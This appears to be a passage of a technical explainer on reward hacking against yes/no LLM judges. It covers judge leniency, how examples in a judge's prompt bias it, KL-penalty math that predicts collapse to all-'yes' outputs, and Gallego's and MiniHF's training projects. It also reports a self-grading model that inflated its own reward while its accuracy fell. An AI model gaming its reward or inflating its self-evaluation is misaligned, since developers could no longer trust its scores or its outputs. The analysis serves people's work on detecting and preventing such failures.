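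This result matters for the collapse to yes because the judges accepted the bare word even though no generator had trained against them. It doesn't show that a collapse would earn more reward than answering correctly, because these judges also accepted nearly all correct answers. But a generator that can't yet answer many questions correctly earns less reward by trying, so the bare word could still earn it more.

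### Examples in the judge's prompt

A judge's leniency also depends on what else is in its prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured this with a judge that works much like a yes/no reward model. Llama-3.1-8B judged answers to questions about videos against reference answers, and its verdict was whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher logit. The prompt contained four worked examples with verdicts. The researchers changed only these examples, then compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 200 answers from each of two datasets.

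| "Yes" and "No" among the examples | Accepted on NExT-QA (people: 56.5%) | Accepted on MSVD-QA (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 and 2 (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

When most of its examples were "Yes", the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. On NExT-QA it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Mostly "No" examples did not cause a similar lean towards rejection.

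A judge can accept answers about as often as people do and still be inaccurate. With mostly "No" examples, the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA was only 1.5 points above the human rate, but it wrongly accepted 33 answers and wrongly rejected 30. It disagreed with people on nearly a third of the answers, but the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out.

Zhao and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that GPT-3, when used as a classifier, favours the label most common among its examples and labels that come late in the prompt. The first effect suggests that "No" examples should lower acceptance about as much as "Yes" examples raise it. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already leans towards acceptance, so "Yes" examples add to the lean while "No" examples first have to cancel it. Their data give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly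 fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. They didn't record the logits, which could have settled the matter. They also kept the order of the examples fixed, so the experiment can't show whether a late "Yes" has more effect.

The evidence for this one-sidedness comes from one set of mostly "Yes" examples and one set of mostly "No" examples, tested with one fairly small judge. The "Yes" set also had a different mix of question types, though that probably doesn't explain a jump this large. In a test with only one example in the prompt, answers also scored 5 to 7 points higher when the example's verdict was "Yes".

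Given the experiment's result, some of the leniency that Jain and colleagues measured in *Beyond Consensus* may have come from their prompt, which contained one worked example with the verdict "valid". They didn't test the same judges with an "invalid" example, so it is impossible to tell how much of the leniency the prompt caused.

### Leaning towards approval and leaning towards the word "yes"

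Studies disagree on whether language models favour the word "yes" itself. Dentella and colleagues (2023) found a bias towards "yes", while Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a lean towards "no". Acquiescence is the survey-research term for people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

The wording of the question may explain part of the disagreement. When "yes" means approval, lenient and acquiescent judges both say "yes" too often. But when "no" is the good answer, as with Gallego's question "Is this text too repetitive?", a lenient judge says "no" too often, while an acquiescent judge still says "yes" too often. A judge that leans towards "no", as Braun reports, would be too generous on this question and too strict on "Is this movie review positive?" The judges in *Judging the Judges* and *Beyond Consensus* answered "correct" or "valid",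 so their leniency isn't evidence that they prefer the word "yes".

In a test where the right answer is always "no", every mistake is a "yes", so a model that merely guesses when unsure will appear to have a yes bias. The way researchers summarise the results can also change the conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo looks lenient by the P_+ estimate of 0.69, yet it gave seven of the nine models in *Judging the Judges* lower marks than people did. This can happen because about 70% of the answers were correct, so wrongly rejecting 4% of them cancels out wrongly accepting 9% of the incorrect ones.

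Models differ too. Given the same answers and instructions, Llama-2 70B accepted nearly four times as large a share of wrong answers as GPT-4 Turbo did. Llama-3.1-8B went from no visible lean to a strong one when Ahmad and colleagues changed the examples it was given. A finding about one model and prompt is therefore a poor guide to another. The evidence that judges accept too many bad outputs is considerably stronger than the evidence that they are biased towards the word "yes". A developer can check for both problems by asking the question in positive and negative forms about texts that people have already labelled.

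### Why correcting for the bias doesn't protect a reward

If a judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct for them. Let g be the share of a generator's outputs that are good. The share that the judge accepts is then:

accepted = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Solving for g gives:

g = (accepted − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

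For the imaginary judge that accepts 82.5% of outputs, this is (0.825 − 0.70) / 0.25 = 0.50, which is correct.

Jain and colleagues based their correction on the first equation. They fitted the quality of all 14 generators and both rates of all 14 judges together, making the equation match the observed acceptance rates as closely as possible while keeping the results consistent with the available human labels. Without labels, the largest error in a generator's estimated quality was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one generator, the method did about as well as the minority veto, and with labels for five, the error on the remaining generator fell to 1.2 points.

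This is a good way to compare finished models, but it doesn't fix a training reward. Training a generator requires a score for each output, and this method only estimates what share of the outputs is good. It also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every generator. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that a judge's ability to spot a bad output may depend on the type of error or on which generator produced it.

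Training can break that assumption because the generator keeps changing. Suppose half its outputs are still bad, but the bad ones are now of a kind that the judge rejects only 5% of the time instead of 30%. The judge now accepts 95% of all outputs. The correction still uses the old rate, so it gives (0.95 − 0.70) / 0.25 = 1.00, an estimate that every output is good when half are bad.

Subtracting a constant from each score fails for a similar reason. Suppose a judge's log-odds for a text are the sum of the text's real merit and a bias. An honest review has a merit of 2 and a bias of 1, so it scores 3. A strange text has a merit of −4 but a bias of 8, so it scores 4. The developer measures the bias on honest reviews and subtracts 1 from every score. The review now scores 2 and the strange text scores 3, so the generator still gets a higher reward for writing the strange text.

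A constant correction has some use. With hard verdicts, it moves the threshold so that fewer outputs pass. When the reward is the probability p, it can spread out scores bunched near 1. But it doesn't change how the texts rank, and neither does the correction that Holtzman and colleagues proposed.

A bias is easier to correct when the developer, rather than the generator, controls what triggers it. The developer chooses the order of two responses, the polarity of the question and the verdicts in the examples. Averaging over both orders or both polarities cancels a fixed preference, and balanced examples removed the inflation that Ahmad and colleagues found. Other biases depend on features that the generator controls, such as how emotional or vague a response is, whether it contains a citation and whether it consists only of the word "Yes". A developer can measure the average effect of these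 features on a fixed set of texts, but the generator can write texts where the effect is larger.

The generator also writes part of the judge's prompt. A zero-shot judge is given no examples by the developer, so in principle it avoids the problem that Ahmad and colleagues describe. But an output could itself contain questions followed by "Yes", and these might influence the judge much as examples with favourable verdicts would. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this, since they changed the examples and left the answers alone. A developer could easily test it by adding such lines to texts that people have already labelled bad and checking whether the judge's probability of "yes" goes up.

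## What theory says about maximising a judge's yes

If a judge scores the bare word "yes" slightly above an honest reply, whether the generator ends up writing only "yes" depends on the size of the score gap, how unlikely the starting model was to write a bare "yes", and the strength of the KL penalty. A short formula combines the three for an idealised generator that can produce any distribution over replies and trains until its objective stops improving.

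### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π0(y) be the starting model's probability of writing the reply y, π(y) the generator's current probability of writing it, and r(y) its reward. Training maximises:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π0(y))

Both sums run over all possible replies. The first is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence of the generator from the starting model. The developer chooses β, the coefficient of the penalty.

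If β is zero, only the average reward counts, and the best generator writes nothing but the reply with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It can happen even when the reward is accurate. If a judge scored film reviews perfectly, one review would still score highest, and the best generator would write that review every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising the average reward. The KL penalty counteracts that pressure but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty.

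If β is above zero, the best generator is:

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the π0 terms cancel:

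J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The last term is the KL divergence of the generator from π*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the only maximum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same result holds for rewards learned from human preferences and for automatic checks of correctness. It also holds for a judge's "yes", provided the judge is frozen, so that r(y) does not change during training.

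Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as an update of beliefs. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and a small β gives the evidence a lot of weight. Every reply the starting model could write keeps a nonzero probability, but because the reward is exponentiated, a reply can go from practically impossible to practically certain.

To compare two replies, divide one probability by the other. Z then drops out, as *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, shows:

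π*(y1) / π*(y2) = π0(y1) / π0(y2) × exp((r(y1) − r(y2)) / β)

### A worked example

Suppose that replies consisting only of "yes" have a total probability of 10^−30 under the starting model, and that the judge's probability of answering "yes" is 0.999 for these replies and 0.9 for each good reply. Almost all of the starting model's other replies are good.

If the reward is this probability, the all-yes replies get 0.099 more than the good ones. At the optimum, the ratio of all-yes replies to good replies is 10^−30 × exp(0.099/β). The two are equally common when 0.099/β equals ln(10^30), or about 69.1, which gives a β of about 0.0014. Below that value, the all-yes replies are more common.

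With the log-odds reward, the all-yes replies get log(0.999/0.001) = 6.91 and the good replies get log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The difference is 4.71, so the all-yes replies dominate at any β below 4.71/69.1, or about 0.068. The judge's probabilities are the same in both cases, but the log-odds reward needs a penalty nearly 50 times as strong to prevent the collapse.

The smallest possible KL divergence for a generator that writes only all-yes replies is also 69.1. Collapsing to those replies therefore increases the KL-penalised reward when the extra reward exceeds 69.1 × β.

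The optimal generator switches abruptly to all-yes replies as the penalty weight β falls. With the log-odds reward, these replies make up 0.2% of its output at a β of 0.075 and 97% at 0.065. A developer who weakens the penalty slightly and sees no harm therefore has little evidence that another small reduction would be safe.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, quotes both this and the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the example, the regularity is that the judge approves of good replies. It holds almost perfectly for the starting model, which would produce an exception once in 10^30 replies. With a small β, the optimal generator produces almost only exceptions.

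### Which assumptions carry the result

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the β below which all-yes replies dominate.

| Change to the example | Reward is the probability | Reward is the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0014 | 0.068 |
| All-yes replies have probability 10^−60 | 0.0007 | 0.034 |
| All-yes replies have probability 10^−4 | 0.011 | 0.51 |
| Judge gives all-yes replies 0.99999 | 0.0014 | 0.13 |
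| Judge gives good replies 0.5 | 0.0072 | 0.10 |
| Judge gives good replies 0.99 | 0.00013 | 0.033 |
| Judge gives all-yes replies 0.85 | never | never |

The figure of 10^−30 is invented, but the result depends on it only through its logarithm, so squaring it only halves the threshold. The third row could describe a task where a one-word "Yes" is a natural reply, such as answering trivia questions. Collapse is far easier there than in story writing.

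The last row matters most because it shows that no value of β makes "yes" win if the judge scores it below the good replies. The two reward formulas differ at the top of the judge's scale. Raising the verdict on all-yes replies from 0.999 to 0.99999 leaves the probability reward's threshold unchanged but doubles the log-odds reward's threshold.

The example also assumes that every good reply gets exactly 0.9, but real replies vary. Suppose one honest reply in a thousand gets 0.999, the same as the all-yes replies. These excellent replies start out 10^27 times as common as the all-yes replies, and because the rewards are equal, that ratio stays the same at every β. The optimal generator then writes excellent stories. All-yes replies can dominate only if they score higher than the best honest text that the starting model has a reasonable chance of writing. If the judge gives them 0.9999 and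 the excellent stories 0.999, the β below which they dominate is 0.000014 for the probability reward but still 0.037 for the log-odds reward.

Penalties in this range are common in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 against a 14-billion-parameter judge, and none stopped the generator from exploiting the judge. A coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the reward, so these values can't be compared directly with those in the table.

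### Why "yes" in the text could raise the judge's "yes"

The formula takes the judge's preference for "yes" as given. One explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns they have just read. The judge reads the generator's text just before it answers, so if that text is "yes" repeated many times, another "yes" is a natural continuation, whatever the question was.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* by repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt to LLaMA-7B. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then tested models from 125 million to 65 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, one of which consisted of random words. After ten repetitions, the probability of the repeated sentence had risen greatly in every model.

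When Yan and colleagues replaced most of the words in each repetition of a sentence with random ones, even a single word that stayed the same became more likely. When two neighbouring words stayed the same, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repetitions. When other words stood between the two, it rose to about 0.2, and the number of words between them made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models.

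Language models probably learn their tendency to repeat words from ordinary text. In a 5.7-billion-token sample of English Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model has to learn this pattern to predict text well.

This may make a judge approve of a row of "yes", but that is conjecture. Yan and colleagues measured how models continue text, whereas a judge reads a question between the last "yes" and its own answer. Many judges have also had instruction tuning, so they may answer the question instead of continuing the pattern. The finding about distant words suggests that the effect could persist despite the question in between. The experiment by Ahmad and colleagues also suggests this, because a judge accepted more answers when most of the example verdicts were "Yes". However, those verdicts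 had the same format as the judge's own answer, and a generator's "yes" may not.

If the conjecture is right, subtracting the "No" logit offers little protection, because it removes whatever raises both words together, while a row of "yes" raises "Yes" more than "No". The explanation would also work with a frozen judge. Other explanations are possible. A judge might take the bare word for an answer to its own question or, as Thakur and colleagues suggested, might handle a text badly when there is nothing in it to evaluate.

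### Repetition gets cheaper

The same tendency in the generator lowers the KL divergence of a long row of "yes". If the starting model gave every "yes" in a story a probability of one in a thousand, a reply of 200 of them would have a KL divergence of 200 × 6.9, or about 1,380, and almost no reward could outweigh that. But the starting model also continues patterns. If the first ten add 6.9 each and the model gives each later one a probability of 0.99, the first ten add 69 and the other 190 together add 1.9. The total is 71, close to the figure in the worked example.

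Measurements support the general pattern in this calculation, though its numbers are invented. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that sentences that start with a higher probability also have a higher probability after repetition, so common phrases lead into a loop most easily. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and talk at the same time. Their repetition loops consisted mostly of short, frequent words, including "yeah" and "okay", and the word that came to dominate was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple" into the speech, the more often the models repeated it. No judge was rewarding these words, so models can start repeating themselves even without a reward for doing so.

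Other strange texts require a much larger KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used a search program to find token sequences that a conventional reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. Their best sequence raised the reward from 0.33 to 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340. Writing it just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A generator could gain more from a row of "yes", because it is overrated and requires little divergence.

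### How training gets there

A reply with probability 10^−30 will practically never turn up by chance. A program that sampled a billion replies per second would need about 30 trillion years to expect a single one. The generator learns only from replies it has written, so any collapse has to happen gradually.

Suppose one story in a thousand ends in "yes", and this ending earns slightly more reward than the same story without it. A few thousand samples contain several such stories, and training makes the ending more common. Once most stories end in "yes", at least one in a thousand will add a second "yes", and probably more, because a model is more likely to continue a repetition than to start one. Finding ten "yes"es one at a time takes something like 10,000 samples, while finding all ten at once would take 10^30. If replies have a maximum length, each new "yes" eventually replaces a word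 of the story.

The argument fails if any early step lowers the reward. A judge might give a good story a lower score when it ends with a stray "yes", even if it would give a whole page of "yes" 0.999. The generator would then keep writing stories instead of moving towards the page of "yes". The formula for π* doesn't show this because it only compares endpoints.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed the process for a simplified generator. Each output y has a fixed list of features φ(y), its logit is a weighted sum of these features, and training adjusts the weights in very small steps with no sampling noise. There is one prompt and no KL penalty. The logit of y then changes at the rate:

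π(y) A(y) |φ(y)|² + Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z)·φ(y)

The sum runs over all other outputs z. A is an output's reward minus the current average reward, and φ(z)·φ(y) measures how similar two outputs are. For an all-yes reply, the first term starts at around 10^−30, too small to have any effect, but the sum can be much larger. Stories that contain a few "yes" are common enough to matter and share features with the all-yes reply. If they earn more than the average reward, training raises the all-yes reply's logit along with theirs. The all-yes reply can therefore become likely without the generator ever having written one.

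Shang and colleagues also proved that wrong rewards on very rare outputs make little difference for a limited time, and they call such errors benign. The guaranteed period grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so it roughly doubles when an output goes from one in a thousand to one in a million. This fits JD-P's warning that the trouble comes from training too long, although the proof doesn't show that a collapse follows the safe period.

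Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it doesn't train the model, so nothing accumulates from one round to the next. The starting model writes N replies, the judge scores them, and the program keeps the best one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of the resulting output from the starting model is at most log N − (N−1)/N. Earlier work often gave this upper limit as the exact value. If a model has two equally likely replies, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is.

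The limit is 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 12.8 for N = 1,000,000, but a collapse to all-yes replies needs 69.1. The chance that 1,000 samples include an all-yes reply is at most 10^−27. Best-of-N can still pick a bad reply that the judge overrates, but only one that the starting model writes about once in N tries. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves much further from the starting model than best-of-N does.

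### When the judge is almost certain

For most of the path to collapse, the judge already gives "yes" a high probability, and the choice of reward formula matters a great deal there. If p is the probability of "yes", a small increase in the judge's log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. This factor is 0.09 when p is 0.9, about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. If the reward is the log-odds itself, the factor is always 1.

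Suppose a generator's replies get p = 0.99, one more "yes" would raise the judge's log-odds by 0.5, and the starting model would add that word with probability 0.9. Adding it increases the KL divergence by 0.105, which is a penalty of 0.0053 when β is 0.05. The probability reward rises by only 0.0039, less than the penalty, so the extra "yes" lowers the total. The log-odds reward rises by 0.5, nearly 100 times the penalty.

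*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that lowering the reward ceiling in PPO training raised the generator's win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect and lowered the measured reward. The paper recommends rewards that grow quickly at first and then level off. The probability of "yes" has roughly this shape, which is lost when the log-odds is used as the reward instead.

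Kwa and colleagues give a more general reason to prefer bounded rewards. A reward's errors are heavy-tailed if extremely large ones are rare, but not rare enough to keep their effect on the average small. When errors are heavy-tailed, a generator can reach any average reward by writing an extreme case a tiny fraction of the time, with a KL divergence close to zero and no gain in real quality. A bounded reward rules this out. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed on the whole. The log-odds reward has no upper limit in principle, but nobody has shown that a yes/no judge's errors are heavy-tailed, and the collapse in the worked example doesn't depend on heavy-tailed errors.

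Group normalisation, which standardises the rewards of several replies to the same prompt, can cancel the protection that a bounded reward gives. If half the replies get 0.9990 and half get 0.9991, the standard deviation is only 0.00005. If the program applies the KL penalty separately, dividing the rewards by this number has the same effect as multiplying β by it. A β of 0.05 then acts like one of 0.0000025, far below the threshold in the worked example.

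Hard verdicts differ because a group of replies that all get a "yes" gives no training signal. If the judge always gives its more likely answer, the good replies and the all-yes replies in the worked example all earn 1, so their ratio at the optimum stays at 10^−30 for every β. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with the rejected replies filtered out. But if the program samples the verdict, the average reward is again p, and the earlier threshold applies again.

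A real generator may be unable to reach the filtered distribution, and a very repetitive distribution is easier to represent. Dymetman demonstrated this with a toy generator that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A reply passes if its first and last digits match. The starting model passed about 35% of the time. The generator chose each digit based only on the previous one, so it had no access to the first digit when choosing the third. At a β of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, even though nine sequences earned full reward.

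A weak penalty is enough to cause such a collapse if repetition is the generator's easiest way to pass every time, even without a preference for the repeated digit. When Dymetman let the generator see both previous digits, it could represent the ideal distribution but still collapsed at small β. Starting from a generator trained with a moderate β largely prevented this, so the path of training caused the collapse. This toy example, with 27 possible replies, shows that training doesn't always reach the optimum, though it doesn't show what a large language model will do.

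In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied how accepted errors spread when verdicts are hard and the judge is frozen. They assume that the judge accepts every correct reply and some wrong ones. If p is now the share of replies it accepts, the log of the ratio of accepted wrong replies to correct ones changes at a rate of p(1 − p) times the sum of two terms. The first is positive when the changes that make correct replies more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted wrong replies over correct ones. The second is never negative, and for a given generator it grows with the share of wrong replies among those accepted, so an increase in accepted errors can speed up further increases. Because p(1 − p) is zero once the judge accepts everything, hard verdicts can push the generator towards "yes" only while the judge still rejects some replies.

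### A judge that learns along with the generator

All of this assumes a frozen judge, like the one in MiniHF. If the same model generates and judges, and the judge receives every update, the reward changes during training and the formula for π* no longer applies.

A simple example shows what can go wrong when writing and judging share a parameter. Suppose the model adds a number b, initially zero, to the logit of "yes" in every context. When it writes, the log-odds of "yes" at some point in a story are −8 + b. When it judges, its log-odds of approving a text are s + b, where s depends on the text. If s is −3 for a bad story, the model initially writes "yes" at that point 0.03% of the time and approves the bad story with probability 4.7%.

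If stories containing a "yes" get slightly more reward than the others, training raises b, because a higher b makes the generator write them more often. The judge uses the same b, so as a side effect it becomes more likely to approve every text, including bad stories. At b = 10, the generator writes "yes" 88% of the time, and the judge approves the bad story with probability 99.9%.

PPO and similar methods treat each reward as a fixed number when they compute an update. Differentiating the judge's score as well would make the problem worse, because the log-odds reward rises by exactly 1 for each unit increase in b, whatever the text. If b affected only the judge's answers, raising it would not increase the KL penalty, which measures only changes in what the generator writes.

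The evidence on judges that learn is mixed. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's average reward on a summarisation task rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward was an outside score. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they determined it.

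This route is more direct than the one through b. The model wrote the grade as part of its output, so training reinforced high grades as it would any other word that earned a high reward. In a yes/no reward model, a program reads the judge's probabilities and the generator never writes the verdict. The outcome also varied, as Mistral-7B inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

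*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found the opposite of what the shared-parameter argument suggests. Its reward was self-certainty, a measure of how confident a model is in the text of an answer. The generator quickly learned to exploit this score when a frozen copy of the starting model supplied it, but training stayed stable and showed no signs of exploitation when the generator's own updated weights did. A frozen judge's flaws stay the same throughout training, whereas an updated judge's flaws can shift before the generator has fully exploited them. Self-certainty isn't a yes/no verdict, so this result doesn't refute the argument about b, but it shows that sharing weights isn't always the more dangerous choice.

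### When no collapse follows

For a frozen judge, the objective J rules out a collapse in many cases. At the start of training the KL divergence is zero, so J equals the starting model's average reward. A generator that writes only all-yes replies has a J of at most their reward minus 69.1 × β. If this bound is lower than the starting value, training that never lowers J can't end in all-yes replies. The argument doesn't need the generator to be able to represent every distribution, so it also covers Dymetman's toy. Real training is noisy and sometimes lowers J, so in practice the bound needs to be below the starting value by some margin.

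With a probability reward, this gives a guarantee that holds for any judge. No reply can earn more than 1 above the starting average, so any β above 1/69.1, or about 0.0145, is enough. For a one-word "Yes" with a starting probability of 10^−4, β has to be above 0.11. The log-odds reward offers no such guarantee because its range has no fixed limit, and neither does group normalisation, because it changes the scale of the reward during training.

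The judge's scores can also be enough to prevent the collapse. If all-yes replies score no higher than the starting model's average reply, the collapse can't raise J at any β. If they score higher, but honest replies that the starting model gives far more often score equally high, the optimum favours the honest replies, though training might still get stuck elsewhere. The same is true of hard verdicts that accept the good replies. A run can also end before the collapse happens, or the early steps towards it may score lower than the replies they would replace.

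Most of these conditions can be checked before training. A developer can give the judge a few rows of "yes", compare their scores with those of ordinary replies, and compute how likely the starting model is to write such rows. But the judge may also overrate some other phrase that nobody thought to test, and recording the rewards during training won't reveal such a phrase either. Moya and colleagues proved that the prompts, replies and verdicts from a run look exactly the same whether the accepted replies are right or wrong, so an algorithm with no other information about correctness can't tell which they are. Someone has to check a sample of the replies by a standard other than the judge's.

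## Two open-source projects that trained against a yes/no question

In 2023, Gallego and JD-P each trained language models against a yes/no question and released their code. In *ZYN*, Gallego's generators scored better on every task after training, while JD-P warned that generators trained too long with MiniHF ended up writing "yes". Both were building tools rather than studying this failure, so their accounts leave out much of what would explain the difference.

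### What Gallego trained

Gallego's generators had between 82 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and none had been instruction-tuned. The judge was Flan-T5-large, except in the gun ownership experiment, which used the larger Flan-T5-XL. Gallego trained the generators with PPO in every experiment.

For the film reviews, Gallego trained GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and GPT-Neo-1.3B, then tested them by having them continue the first two words of 64 random IMDB reviews. A sentiment classifier not used in training rated the results. In another experiment, Gallego trained GPT-Neo-1.3B and Pythia-410M to write less abusive text, using the question "Does this text contain toxic speech?". Two hate-speech classifiers, also not used in training, rated the results.

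In the table, the judge's score is the average probability it gave to the answer that Gallego wanted.

| Generator and aim | Judge's score | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, positive reviews | 0.51 → 0.97 | positive sentiment 0.59 → 0.99 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, positive reviews | 0.61 → 0.98 | positive sentiment 0.61 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2, reviews about boring characters | 0.22 → 0.53 | no before-and-after figures |
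| GPT-2, reviews about thrilling plots | 0.42 → 0.60 | no before-and-after figures |
| GPT-2, professional-sounding reviews | 0.58 → 0.80 | no before-and-after figures |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, less toxic text | 0.27 → 0.50 | flagged by first classifier 6% → 5% |
| Pythia-410M, less toxic text | 0.29 → 0.74 | flagged by first classifier 11% → 2% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B, opinions against guns | 0.39 → 0.72 | none |
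| GPT-Neo-2.7B, opinions for guns | 0.61 → 0.86 | none |

The film reviews are the best evidence that the method works, because a measure outside the training loop rose along with the judge's score. But the classifier measures only sentiment, so it would probably also give a high score to a text that repeated "wonderful" fifty times.

The toxicity results are less consistent. The judge's score for GPT-Neo-1.3B nearly doubled, but the share of its texts that the first classifier flagged barely changed. The second classifier flagged 5% of them before training and none afterwards. It flagged none of Pythia-410M's texts before or after training, though their average hate-speech score fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

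The judge's starting score of 0.27 means that it gave "Yes, this is toxic" an average probability of 73%, even though neither classifier flagged more than 6% of the texts. Toxic speech is a broader category than hate speech, but the wide gap suggests that Flan-T5-large gave "yes" far too high a probability. Training could still work because it depends on which texts score higher than others, not on whether the average is right.

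### What the sample texts look like

For the three other kinds of film review, Gallego had no classifier and asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a larger model than the judge, to rate how well each text fitted the question. These ratings agreed moderately well with the judge's scores, with rank correlations of 0.69 for boring characters, 0.68 for thrilling plots and 0.53 for professional style. Gallego doesn't report whether the ratings went up with training. The paper also doesn't give separate correlations for the trained generators, which would show whether the judge became less reliable as the generators adapted to it.

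The published samples suggest that the generator may have settled for general criticism or praise, which was apparently enough to score well with the judge. After training on "Does this movie review focus on boring characters?", GPT-2 wrote that "the script is ill-conceived and the script is a non-starter". It also complained about the acting and the cast but never mentioned a character, and the judge scored the text 0.75. A review from a generator trained to sound professional praised a film for "quite a deal of skill development" and scored 0.96. These are single samples, so they can't show how common the problem was.

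The gun experiment used 17 survey questions for training and only three for evaluation. When asked whether every citizen should have a gun, the generator trained to favour guns replied, "The NRA says what? All of them? All United States." The judge rated this reply as almost certainly not against guns. That was probably correct, but the reward didn't require the reply to make sense.

Gallego also trained an 82-million-parameter generator to write prompts for image models, with questions such as "Is this text describing a futuristic scene?". Across six such questions, the judge's average score rose from 0.51 to 0.71. The score for an award-winning photograph rose from 0.65 to 0.97, but the score for a multicoloured floral scene rose only from 0.15 to 0.27. Both before and after training, Gallego generated five candidates for each prompt and kept the best one, so these scores are for the generators'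 better attempts.

The sample prompts contain some repetition and some wording that appears to come from the question, although Gallego reports that the trained generator avoided repetition and overfitting to the question's exact words. The generator trained on the photograph question put "award winning photograph" in its prompt, and the one trained on the futuristic scene wrote "futuristic cyberpunk future space village village". The floral prompt included "Butterfly, Butterfly". People who write image prompts do use phrases like "award winning photograph", so copying the question may count as success here. In a story or a review, the same habit would be an early sign that the generator was learning to get a "yes" from the judge rather than to write well.

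### Two collapses that Gallego avoided

Gallego reports trouble with collapse in the preliminary runs that rewarded only the "Yes" logit, and again when explaining why the question "Is this text too repetitive?" was added for the film reviews. The paper contains no samples from either kind of failed run, so readers can't tell whether any of them ended in "yes" or in some other repetitive text.

Gallego gives the scores for the positive-review question and the average of both questions, so we can calculate the score for the second question, which is the judge's probability that a text was not too repetitive. That probability rose from about 0.56 to 0.67 for GPT-2 and from about 0.56 to 0.71 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. By the judge's scores, the reviews became less repetitive as they became more positive. Gallego didn't check repetition independently, though counting repeated phrases would have been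 easy.

The second question also happens to protect against "yes" in particular, because its good answer is "no". Suppose a page of "yes" makes the judge answer "yes" to any question that follows, with probability 0.999. The page gets 0.999 for being positive and 0.001 for not being repetitive, an average of 0.50. If the judge instead detects the repetition and gives the page 0.05 on the second question, the average is 0.52. The trained GPT-2 averaged 0.82 and the untrained one 0.53, so a collapse to "yes" would lower the reward even without a KL penalty.

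The toxicity question has the same advantage, as does the gun question when the aim is to favour guns. The remaining experiments each used a question whose good answer was "yes". Gallego reports no collapse in those either. The contrast between "Yes" and "No" may have prevented it, or the runs may have been too short for it to develop. The paper doesn't give their length and refers readers to the code for the training settings. It also has no training curves or repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is weak evidence about what longer training would have done.

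### MiniHF's judge and the warning about "yes"

MiniHF puts two LoRA adapters on a base model such as GPT-J. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the base model's weights. One adapter makes the base model a generator and the other makes it a judge. JD-P froze the judge's adapter so that training could not raise the reward by changing the judge.

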